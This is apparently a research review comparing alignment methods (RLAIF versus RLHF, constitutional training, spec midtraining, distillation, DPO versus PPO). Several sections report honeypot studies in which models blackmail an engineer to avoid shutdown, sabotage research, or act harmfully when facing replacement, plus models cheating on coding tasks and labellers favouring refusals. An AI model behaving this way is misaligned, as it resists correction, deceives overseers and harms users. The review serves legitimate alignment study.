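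The description is a bit too simple, since people also have shared biases and models can be erratic. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times for 18 percent of pairs, and PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so for 56 percent. They averaged the labels from the two orders, which gives many of these pairs nearly even labels that have little effect on training.

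How much weight to give agreement with human labellers depends on why developers use them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Labellers may extend the designers' judgments to new cases, supply evidence about facts or community standards, or have some authority over the system as representatives of the public.

A model that follows the designers' guidelines closely could be a better labeller than a crowd worker, even if it agrees with crowd workers less, when the labellers only stand in for the designers. If the labellers are meant to represent the public, a model couldn't replace them even if it agreed with them perfectly, because people would no longer be making the choices themselves.

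### A direct test on three tasks

Lee and colleagues ran an early direct test of AI labels against human labels. For each task, they trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs, then ran reinforcement learning with each. Human evaluators ranked the resulting models' answers for summarization and helpful dialogue. For harmless dialogue, they rated each answer separately as harmless or harmful. The table also gives each reward model's accuracy in predicting human preferences it had not seen.

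| Task and measure | SFT | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to SFT | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to SFT | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |
| Summaries: reward-model accuracy | – | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful dialogue: reward-model accuracy | – | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue: reward-model accuracy | – | 72.1% | 69.7% |

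In head-to-head comparisons, evaluators preferred RLAIF to RLHF 50 percent of the time on summaries and 52 percent on helpful dialogue, which is effectively a tie. RLAIF did clearly better on harmless dialogue.

The harmlessness result is odd, because the reward model trained on human labels was slightly better at predicting human preferences than the one trained on AI labels. The human labels came from a dataset Anthropic had collected earlier under its own instructions, so Lee and colleagues' labelling prompt may have been closer to what their evaluators meant by "harmful". The AI-labelled model may also have scored well by refusing more often, since the evaluators rated only harmlessness on this task. The result doesn't show that AI labels produced a better assistant overall.

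In all three tasks, the human-labelled reward models were 2 to 8 points more accurate than the AI-labelled ones, yet RLHF never did significantly better than RLAIF. Lee and colleagues also trained two RLAIF summarizers that differed only in the labelling prompt. Evaluators preferred the one with the more detailed prompt 59 percent of the time, although its reward model was less accurate (74.2 percent versus 77.9). This single comparison suggests that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how well the model it helps train will perform.

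The two arms also differed slightly in ways other than the labels. For summarization, the human-label reward model started from the pretrained PaLM 2 Extra-Small and the AI-label one from the SFT model. Each starting point worked better for its labels, but the choice changed accuracy by about a point at most, so it probably mattered little. Lee and colleagues also chose each run's final checkpoint using a language model's judgments and a manual check of a dozen examples, so a little AI feedback went into the RLHF arm too.

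The bigger concern is that the labeller, PaLM 2 Large, is much larger than the model being trained, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. To test whether this mattered, Lee and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with an Extra-Small labeller. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to the SFT model's 68 percent of the time, not significantly less than the 71 percent with the large labeller. Correcting for length lowered both figures to 59 percent. Yet the small labeller agreed with people on only 62.7 percent of pairs.

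An experiment in helpful dialogue used direct RLAIF with the same checkpoint as both the rater and the starting model. Evaluators preferred the trained model to the starting model 66 percent of the time.

AI feedback can therefore help without a stronger labeller. But the small labeller may have succeeded only because the model could already do the task, as with the random rewards in Wu and colleagues' experiments. If so, the tie between human and AI labels would be less informative.

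Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, where neither method improved meaningfully on SFT after a correction for length. They left it out of their main results, so the three reported tasks are all ones where both methods worked.

### Stronger teachers

A stronger model can help train another model by writing example answers as well as by labeling pairs of answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tests which is more useful, calling the model that writes the example answers the teacher and the model that labels the pairs the critic. Many open recipes at the time used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic, so a gain after the feedback stage could come from the feedback itself or from the switch to a stronger model.

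To separate these explanations, Sharma and colleagues took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public dataset with answers from GPT-3.5. They trained several pretrained models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, in the following way:

1. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10 percent of the prompts.
2. For each remaining prompt, they paired a GPT-3.5 answer with one from the fine-tuned model, and GPT-4 picked the better of the two.
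3. They trained the fine-tuned model on these pairs with DPO.

They compared this pipeline with plain SFT on all the prompts, using answers from either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They also ran the pipeline with GPT-4 as both teacher and critic.

| Teacher | Prompts used for SFT | Critic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | 10% | GPT-4 | Often more than 10 points above the baseline, but much less with Llama 7B |
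| GPT-4 | 100% | None | As good as or better than GPT-3.5 answers with GPT-4 feedback |
| GPT-4 | 10% | GPT-4 | Little or no better than SFT on GPT-4 answers alone |

SFT alone on GPT-4's answers matches or exceeds the gain from AI feedback, and feedback adds little once GPT-4 has written the example answers. Someone who ran only the first two arms would miss this and conclude that AI feedback is very effective. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains from feedback came almost entirely from the mismatch between a weak teacher and a strong critic. They found a similar pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4.

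The feedback arms used 10% of the prompts for SFT and 90% for feedback because earlier work had found that feedback training needs some SFT first. With Llama 7B, SFT on all the prompts was barely better than SFT on a tenth of them, so the split left most of the prompts for feedback with little loss in SFT quality. That comparison also suggests that the plain SFT arms didn't owe their results to having ten times as many example answers, although Sharma and colleagues report it for no other model.

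Their choice of judge is harder to assess because it could favour either method. In each experiment the critic also judged the final models, with the same prompt. This should favour the feedback arm, which was trained directly on that judge's preferences, and makes SFT's success more surprising. But GPT-4 may also prefer answers written in its own style, which SFT on GPT-4's answers teaches. The Claude experiment has the same problem, because Claude was teacher, critic and judge. Sharma and colleagues also tried three learning rates for SFT but only one for DPO. Feedback might have done better with human judges and equal tuning.

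There is still good reason to expect answers to be more useful than labels, because a label only indicates which of two existing answers is better, whereas an example gives the model a complete good answer. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, the training data contained none of GPT-4's answers, so GPT-4 could only choose between answers from weaker models.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated choice among 100 actions. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. The researchers fitted one policy to 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For a second policy, they sampled 500,000 pairs of actions from the student, labelled them with the true reward, fitted a reward model and calculated the best policy under a KL penalty. Feedback improved the student, but imitating the teacher gave a higher average reward, because the student had sampled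 hardly any good actions for the labels to reinforce. A student that produced some actions above the 80th percentile could overtake the teacher through feedback. The simulation puts feedback at a greater disadvantage than the real experiment did, because in the experiment the teacher wrote one answer in each pair.

The quality of the sampled answers probably isn't the whole explanation, though. When Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, Llama's win rate rose from 45.0 to 47.6 percent and Mistral's fell from 71.1 to 68.5 percent. Both changes are within the noise, and the models stayed more than 20 points apart whichever data they trained on.

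Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback. People writing answers at scale may produce worse ones than they would choose, so human preferences can contain information that human-written examples lack. This is less true of GPT-4, which can write a detailed answer as easily as it can judge one.

### Two methods called RLAIF

The two papers mean different things by "RLAIF". Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE with a reward model, which scored new answers throughout training. Sharma and colleagues used DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs, with half the answers written by the teacher. New answers during training might have helped the DPO models go beyond imitation, but Sharma and colleagues didn't test this.

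The two studies also made different comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human labels but never trained a model on summaries written by PaLM 2 Large, the AI labeller. Sharma and colleagues didn't test human labels, and instead compared AI labels with AI-written answers. The results are compatible, because AI and human labels could be equally useful on Lee and colleagues' tasks even if training on the labeller's own outputs would have worked better than either.

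Two claims are consistent with both papers. AI feedback can improve a model that has had only SFT, and AI labels did about as well as existing human labels on summarization and helpful dialogue. But the gain over SFT can't be taken as a measure of the value of AI feedback when the labeller is more capable than whoever wrote the example answers. To support that interpretation, researchers would need to include a model trained on the labeller's own answers in the comparison.

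But a stronger teacher can't explain all the gains from AI feedback either. The teacher-critic mismatch is a good explanation for the open recipes that Sharma and colleagues studied, but in Lee and colleagues' helpful-dialogue experiment, the labeller and the starting model were identical, so there was no better model to imitate.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests with stronger labelling models have been less favourable to AI labels, although they measure something different. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash relabel about 155,000 pairs that users of the Arena website had labelled. Its labels matched the users' labels on 68 percent of the pairs. It is hard to say whether that is good without knowing how often two users would agree with each other.

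Driss and colleagues then trained small reward models on samples of this data. A model trained on 45,000 human labels did better on held-out preferences than one trained on 110,000 AI labels for other pairs. Training on both sets was better than training on the AI labels alone, but no better than training on the human labels alone. This result can be consistent with the tie that Lee and colleagues found, because their reward models also did worse with AI labels, and the language models they trained with those reward models still tied. Driss and colleagues did not use their reward models to train language models.

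*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also tested labels through reward models. It started from a model with an average score of 71.0 on a set of benchmarks and added public preference pairs checked by either language models or people. Checking by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and human checking raised it by 2.3. When the language models could see similar pairs that people had already labelled, the score was 0.9 points higher than with language models alone.

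The human labels' advantage depended heavily on how people worked, as a separate experiment showed:

| What the human labellers had | Gain in reward-model score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written guidelines and a description of the task | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

Each condition used different pairs, and earlier reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gap between the first two conditions could be mostly noise. The third condition is clearly better. Liu, Zeng and colleagues count it as human annotation because a person made the final decision, but AI models wrote the guidelines and helped with the checking. People who saw only the conversation and the answers did barely better than the language models did in the other experiment. "Human labels" can therefore mean very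 different things, and a study that compares them with AI labels needs to specify how people produced them.

Whether a model can replace human labellers also depends on the task. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a test that takes at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with a model's label, and checks whether the labels still agree about as well. By default, a model passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than about 10 percent. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets covering many kinds of labelling besides preferences. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 if each model used its best prompt. In many of those cases, the model's label increased agreement. But Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of labellers, because the test measures only what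 the whole pool has in common.

Much current work combines human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues found that simply adding AI labels to human ones gave no improvement over human labels alone, and Driss and colleagues later found the same. Driss and colleagues did get a better reward model from the mixture once they learned how much weight to give each preference pair. However, they learned the weights from an additional set of trusted pairs, so the method still needs some good labels.

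*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies how to combine a large set of AI labels with a small set of human ones. In one experiment, the researchers simulated AI labels by flipping 40 percent of the correct labels at random, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. A real AI labeller's systematic errors may be harder to correct than these random flips. The "human" labels in this experiment came from a strong language model.

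For fully trained models, the main evidence that AI labels can match human ones is still Lee and colleagues' study of a small PaLM 2 model, which the 2025 overview of reinforcement learning methods also relies on. According to Lambert, developers now use AI feedback not only to replace human preference labels but also to evaluate models and to score answers against written rubrics during training. In the last two uses, there is often no human label for the same answer, so comparing labels on fixed pairs covers only part of what AI feedback now does.

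## Constitutional training as a package of several changes

Researchers can compare human and AI labels on the same pairs of answers, but constitutional training also changes the example answers and the labeller's instructions. Several studies from 2026 have tested some of these changes.

### The original experiment

Bai and colleagues compared five kinds of assistant. Two were trained with ordinary RLHF, one using human labels for helpfulness only and the other using human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The other three used constitutional training. One had only the supervised stage and two had both stages, one of them with an AI labeller that reasoned step by step before choosing. Crowdworkers chatted with pairs of models and picked the better answer at each turn. Bai and colleagues calculated Elo scores from 10,274 choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness. Elo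 is a rating system from chess in which only the differences between scores have meaning.

The models with both constitutional stages were significantly more harmless than the RLHF models and not much less helpful. The supervised stage alone produced a model that was more harmless than the helpfulness-only assistant but less harmless than the one trained on human harm labels, and less helpful than both.

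The RLHF arms had two disadvantages unrelated to who labelled the pairs. First, only the constitutional runs began reinforcement learning from a model already trained on revised, harmless answers. Second, the human harm labels came from an earlier project in which workers chose the more harmless answer, which favoured evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless, so the RLHF assistant was judged by a different standard from the one it was trained on.

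This probably affected the results. The harmlessness score of the assistant trained on human harm labels fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because the assistant was becoming more evasive. The same assistant kept improving on a separate measure, which estimated how harmful each answer was without comparing it to another model's.

The AI labels were new, and Bai and colleagues could also reword the principles when they disliked the results. When the model became preachy, they rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help. Being able to change the standard without collecting new human labels is an advantage of the method, but it isn't evidence that an AI labeller with principles does better than people given the same instructions.

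Bai and colleagues tested a few components. The number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the revised answers were. Asking for a critique before each revision helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. Both tests used a reward model to score the revised answers, so they don't show how these changes would have affected the final assistants. The arm with step-by-step reasoning was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful, but it also used a different labelling model and limited the label probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent.

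The table lists arms that would have helped to separate the parts.

| Question | Missing arm |
|---|---|
| Do written principles improve the AI labels? | AI labels from a bare question about which answer is less harmful |
| Are AI labels better than human ones here? | New human labels, collected under the same principles |
| How much do the revised example answers contribute? | RLHF that starts from the model trained on those answers |
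| Do principles improve the revisions? | Revisions after a plain request for a less harmful answer |

Even "AI labels without principles" needs a definition. One of the 16 labelling principles asks which response is less harmful, then tells the labeller to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. Any AI labeller needs a question like this, so a version without principles could omit only the advice about the wise person. With two starting models and four kinds of label (old human, new human, AI with a bare question, AI with principles), a full test would have eight arms for harmlessness, of which Bai and colleagues ran two.

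### Answers with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later tested one part of the package more directly, by asking whether example answers work better when they explain the principles behind a choice. They were trying to fix a failure seen in a fictional test, where Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Tests like this are called honeypots because they offer the model a tempting chance to misbehave. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three honeypots: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

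| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 30M tokens of test-like scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| About 30M tokens of such scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| About 85M tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3M tokens of advice to users with ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The advice data without the final rewriting of the answers | 19% |

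The advice figure follows from the statement that rewriting made a 19-fold difference; the post's introduction rounds it down to zero.

The contrast between 15 and 3 percent is fairly well controlled. Both arms used synthetic honeypot prompts and a filter that removed every answer in which the assistant misbehaved. For the better arm, Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction to the system prompt while the model was writing its answers, then deleted the instruction before training. They repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts per arm and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap.

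They conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, which may be right, but the instruction changed more than the reasons. The best version told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, be transparent, follow established norms, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. In a sample answer, the assistant plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The filter only checked that the assistant hadn't taken the bait, so the arms could also differ in what the assistant did instead. Because the 3 percent comes from the best of several instructions, it probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, though selection could hardly produce a gap this large.

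Comparing the advice data with the test-like data varies several things at once. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The dataset is also about 1/28 the size of the larger honeypot set. In addition, Claude rewrote every answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and this step accounted for most of the reduction in misbehaviour. Without it, misbehaviour was 19 percent, close to its starting level. Skipping a similar rewrite of the prompts raised misbehaviour only to 2 percent, which is within the error bars.

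The rewriting result comes from a controlled contrast, and a stronger teacher can't explain it, because Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote the data it was then trained on. But Kutasov and colleagues don't describe an arm in which Claude rewrote the answers to the test-like honeypot scenarios in the same way. Such an arm might have done just as well with 3 million tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that advice is a better subject for training than honeypots.

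### Training data that resembles the test

Training on 85 million tokens of test-like data and training on 3 million tokens of advice produced about the same results on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated assessment of a much wider range of misbehaviour, using an older version of Anthropic's audit. Training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in this assessment, according to their summary, while the advice-trained model had the best overall score of the experimental models.

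A honeypot score is useful because it is evidence of how a model behaves in situations nobody has tested. If a model rarely blackmails anyone in a scenario unlike its training, it probably behaves well in many other scenarios too. If the model was trained on thousands of near copies of the scenario, the same score may show only that it has learned what to do in that kind of story. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. That comparison is only suggestive, since the two production models differ in many other ways.

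Resemblance is also a matter of degree. Claude generated the advice data from a summary of the behaviour the researchers were worried about, and its users are tempted to break norms or get around oversight, much like the assistant in the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and used the honeypots to compare them. So the honeypots weren't fully independent of the advice data either, even though no advice transcript looks like one. The wider assessment is better evidence, and it would be better still if another organisation had designed it. (Models that recognize tests are a separate problem, which can distort scores even when the training data looks nothing like the test.)

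### Teaching principles through documents

Developers can also train a model on principles before training it on example answers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents about its "spec", a description of how it should behave. This step came between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the documents discussed the spec instead of showing conversations that follow it.

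Their simplest experiment isolates the effect of the spec's content well. They first trained two Llama 3.1 8B models on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both models on identical data expressing those preferences. Afterward, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning data was the same, the difference must have come from the documents.

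Li and colleagues then tried something closer to a real safety problem. They wrote a spec about self-preservation, used it to train two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, and tested the models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced. Using both the documents and fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent on Qwen 2.5 and from 54 to 7 percent on Qwen 3. Fine-tuning on answers with visible reasoning, but without the documents, cut the rates to 48 and 14 percent. The fine-tuning conversations were single exchanges that looked nothing like the test, though the spec covered the same subject.

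How much the documents helped depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The documents helped at every size, but on Qwen 3, with the largest sets, fine-tuning on answers with reasoning did almost as well without them, and both scores approached zero. A team with 80,000 good examples might see little benefit from the documents, at least on a test this easy.

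Another comparison used three specs with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added explanations of the values behind them, and the third added enough detailed subrules to match the second in length. All three used the same amount of training data. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more than subrules to stop models from twisting their own rules to justify harm. On Qwen 2.5, the rate of such twisting fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with explanations and to 12 percent with subrules. This comparison comes closer than anything in the 2022 experiment to testing the wording of a constitution, and it suggests that part of the benefit of explanations may come simply from giving the model more detail.

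Kutasov and colleagues got a similar result by training on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Their baseline skipped the document stage, so the conditions differed in the amount of training text as well as its content. A cleaner control would be trained on the same amount of text about something else.

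*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) included that control. In its invented setting, a model chooses ships for trading runs, either to maximize profit or to follow a charter with seven rules. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, some read about dispatchers who seek profit, and others read the same amount of unrelated text. All then learned from examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90 percent of the time after reading about the charter, and chose profit 92 percent of the time after reading about profit.

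This effect was easy to undo. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, charter-following fell from 90 to 13 percent. In ordinary chat, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a comparison based on asking models about their values would have missed the change.

In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples clearly favoured the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. On the other two rules, models trained on the charter documents scored higher than the control, with 53 percent against 19 on GLM-4.5-Air and 37 percent against 26 on Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them. Documents about principles therefore seem to work partly as another source of examples, which makes it harder to separate the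 effect of the principles from that of demonstrations.

### Constitutional distillation against SFT and DPO

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, compared a newer form of constitutional training directly with SFT and DPO. They wanted models to be cautious with their own resources, on the theory that a misaligned but risk-averse AI would accept modest pay for cooperating instead of gambling on rebellion. The target was the utility function

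$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

where $x$ is a gain in dollars. A sure \$40 has a utility of −0.67. A coin flip for \$100 has an expected utility of −0.68, so the agent should take the \$40. But it should turn down a sure \$5 for a 75 percent chance of \$600, because the target is a certain degree of caution and not a blanket fear of risk.

In constitutional distillation, the model answers a prompt without seeing the constitution. A frozen copy of the model, with the constitution in its system prompt, assigns a probability to each token of that answer. Training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's, so that it behaves as if the constitution were always in its system prompt. The method uses no preference pairs or reward model.

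The arms received different information and training data. The constitution contained the formula and an instruction to write out calculations. The distilled models trained on 24 to 31 million tokens of their own answers to 960 open-ended situations, such as deciding whether to leave a secure job. SFT used 1,000 worked solutions, and DPO used 600 pairs, each with a risk-averse and a risk-neutral solution. Both sets had the multiple-choice format of the main test, though with lower stakes. The format favoured SFT and DPO, while the amount of training probably favoured distillation.

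The table shows how often each model made the intended choice, averaged over the three main tests. "Tie-training" is SFT with 300 of the questions replaced by ones whose best options are exactly equal. Dhoot and colleagues wrote 12 versions of the constitution and trained a model on each.

| Method | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen 3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44% | 10% | 19% | 14% |
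| Distillation, average of 12 | 49% | 77% | 32% | 69% |
| Distillation, best of 12 | 54% | 86% | 39% | 91% |
| SFT | 69% | 66% | 19% | 47% |
| Tie-training | 52% | 59% | 16% | 89% |
| DPO | 47% | 11% | 43% | 13% |

The best method varied with model family and size. SFT did best on the smaller Qwen model, although an unusually large share of its answers there were unreadable, and DPO did best on the larger one. On Gemma 31B, the best distilled model narrowly beat tie-training, but the distilled models trailed it by 20 points on average, so the winner depends on which figure is reported. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the best of 12 models with single baseline runs favours their method.

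They then tried four new formats, which placed the choice inside a longer task, had the model make it through a software tool, described it with words like "likely" instead of numbers, or turned it into dividing a budget. The best distilled models scored 90 and 95 percent on the two Qwen models, where no baseline exceeded 57 percent. On Gemma 12B, SFT beat distillation by 85 to 77 percent, and on Gemma 31B, tie-training won by 83 to 75. If distillation is represented by its best model, the method that ranked first on the original format no longer ranked first on any of the four models.

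There is some evidence that Qwen merely memorized a format during SFT, but the Qwen demonstrations also put their reasoning in a separate thinking channel, which the tests switched off. On the budget questions, the typical SFT answer was nine tokens long, while the distilled Qwen models wrote thousands. Some of distillation's advantage may therefore come from having room to calculate. The distilled Gemma 31B model put nothing into the gamble on the budget questions. In a separate test where taking the favourable gamble was always right, it refused all 64 times, so it seems to have learned a general aversion to risk instead of the intended formula.

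In the study's best-controlled comparison, Dhoot and colleagues repeated the distillation with the same prompts and number of steps, but with a constitution about the caretaker of a small-town mineral collection. On Gemma 12B, this model made the intended choice 22 percent of the time, compared with an average of 77 percent for the risk-averse constitutions. On the smaller Qwen model, the gap was only about four points. Wording also mattered on Gemma 31B, where constitutions written as statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") averaged 80 percent, while ones written as procedures ("Whenever a decision touches...") averaged 57 percent.

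### Whether an advantage survives later training

Developers rarely stop training after teaching a model its principles, so a method that performs better at that point may not produce the better final model. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents and high-quality example answers lasted through reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the earlier training.

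In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on a constitution through documents, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They then ran more reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for breaking the constitution's rules. In one experiment, they rewarded it for answering harmful requests phrased in a particular style. They also ran this second round of reinforcement learning on the original model, which had no constitutional training.

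After 60 steps, the constitutional models gave harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests and the original model to 82 percent. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal, so a study that stopped at 60 steps would have reported a 22-point advantage for the constitutional models. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm showed about the same delay, so the delay didn't come specifically from that rule. Continuing to reward following the constitution on some of the other prompts helped a little, but the rate still reached 65 percent.

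The models still differed after their harmful-answer rates converged. In 92 percent of the constitutional models' harmful answers, the reasoning included a claim that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model. On a separate honesty test, lying rose for the original model but barely rose for the constitutional ones. In another experiment, which rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the constitutional models also learned to cheat, but on unrelated writing tasks they cheated only about half as often as the original model. An advantage seems more likely to last on behaviour that the later training doesn't directly reward.

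Khursheed and colleagues also varied the reasons in the constitution. One version gave bare rules, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them from America's national interest. The models differed little, either before or after the opposing training. This appears to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that explaining values helps, but national interest is an odd reason to be honest or avoid harm, and may not work like an ethical explanation. The study also used only one round of constitutional training per version, so it could have missed a modest difference.

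## Why studies of DPO and PPO disagree

Comparisons involving constitutional training are hard to interpret because it changes so many things at once. PPO and DPO should be easier to compare, because they pursue the same objective and can learn from the same preference pairs, but the published results conflict here too. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO as good as PPO or better, while Xu and colleagues report that PPO beat DPO in every test. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a small advantage for PPO. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) placed DPO among the best of seventeen algorithms and PPO well below it.

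The four papers differ in how they set up PPO, what data they gave DPO and, in one case, what they mean by "DPO".

### The original comparison

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the simplest, a GPT-2 model continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier scored how positive they were. The classifier was the true reward, so they could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL distance from the reference model. DPO gained the most at every distance. It even beat a version of PPO that learned from the classifier's scores, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain PPO's lower reward on this task.

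On Reddit summaries, DPO had a win rate of 61 percent to PPO's 57 at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J model, while DPO's held up much better. When people compared the two directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58 percent of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54 percent of the time when the prompt asked which summary was more concise as well as better, but 47 percent when the prompt didn't mention concision. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 36 percent, compared with 26 percent for PPO.

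Rafailov and colleagues did not train their own PPO model for the dialogue task. They tried a public one but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia 2.8B model. As a rough stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 answers from a fine-tuned model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better, but that is weak evidence of how a good PPO run would have done.

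The evidence from human preferences therefore comes from one pair of models trained to summarize Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned DPO's $\beta$ for that task, so DPO may have been able to perform better. They had also improved their PPO code by normalizing rewards and tuning it on the sentiment task, but it is hard to know how close their PPO came to its best possible performance on summaries.

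### An answer that nobody compared

Xu and colleagues argue that DPO has a weakness that PPO lacks, using an example with one prompt and three possible answers. The reference model produces $y_1$ and $y_2$ with equal probability and never produces $y_3$. The dataset contains one pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the trained model gives to $y_1$ and $y_2$. The two reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel, and the DPO loss becomes

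$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss depends only on the ratio $b/a$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $b = 0$, whatever the value of $a$. The loss is therefore zero both for a model that always answers $y_1$ and for one that answers $y_1$ a tenth of the time and $y_3$ the rest of the time, even though no one judged $y_3$ to be good.

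| Model | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One solution that DPO allows | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

PPO's exact solution multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward. The reference probability of $y_3$ is zero, so its probability in the solution is also zero, however high its reward.

The example proves that the DPO loss allows a bad model, but training may not produce one. Suppose the model had a separate adjustable score for each answer. Gradient descent would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged, so $y_3$ could not rise from a small initial probability. Real networks use the same parameters for all answers, so training on $y_1$ and $y_2$ can also change the score of $y_3$. Xu and colleagues observed this in a small simulation with eight prompts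 and eight answers, where DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model in the simulation also overrated some unseen answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

PPO's protection is weaker when the reference probability is small but not zero, as it is for most text. If the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and the reward model scores it 0.7 points above $y_1$, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the exact solution gives $y_3$ a probability of about 69 percent. PPO still has an advantage because it samples from the model as it trains, so if $y_3$ becomes common, PPO will generate it and apply the penalty. Ordinary DPO never generates $y_3$, and its loss does not measure how common the answer has become.

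### Tuned and untuned PPO

Xu and colleagues' most striking results come from programming, where test cases determine whether an answer is right. The table shows results for Code Llama 34B on introductory problems from APPS, a set of programming exercises. A problem counts as solved if at least one of the model's five programs passes the tests.

| Method | Introductory problems solved |
|---|---|
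| SFT | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO, basic version | 18.0% |
| PPO with normalized advantages | 38.1% |
| Also larger batches | 42.3% |
| Also a slowly moving reference model | 44.4% |

Normalizing puts the advantages in a batch on a common scale. The moving reference model gradually follows the model being trained, so the KL penalty doesn't hold the trained model as close to its starting point. Xu and colleagues would have found DPO ahead by 16 points if they had used only the basic version of PPO, but PPO led by 10 with all three changes.

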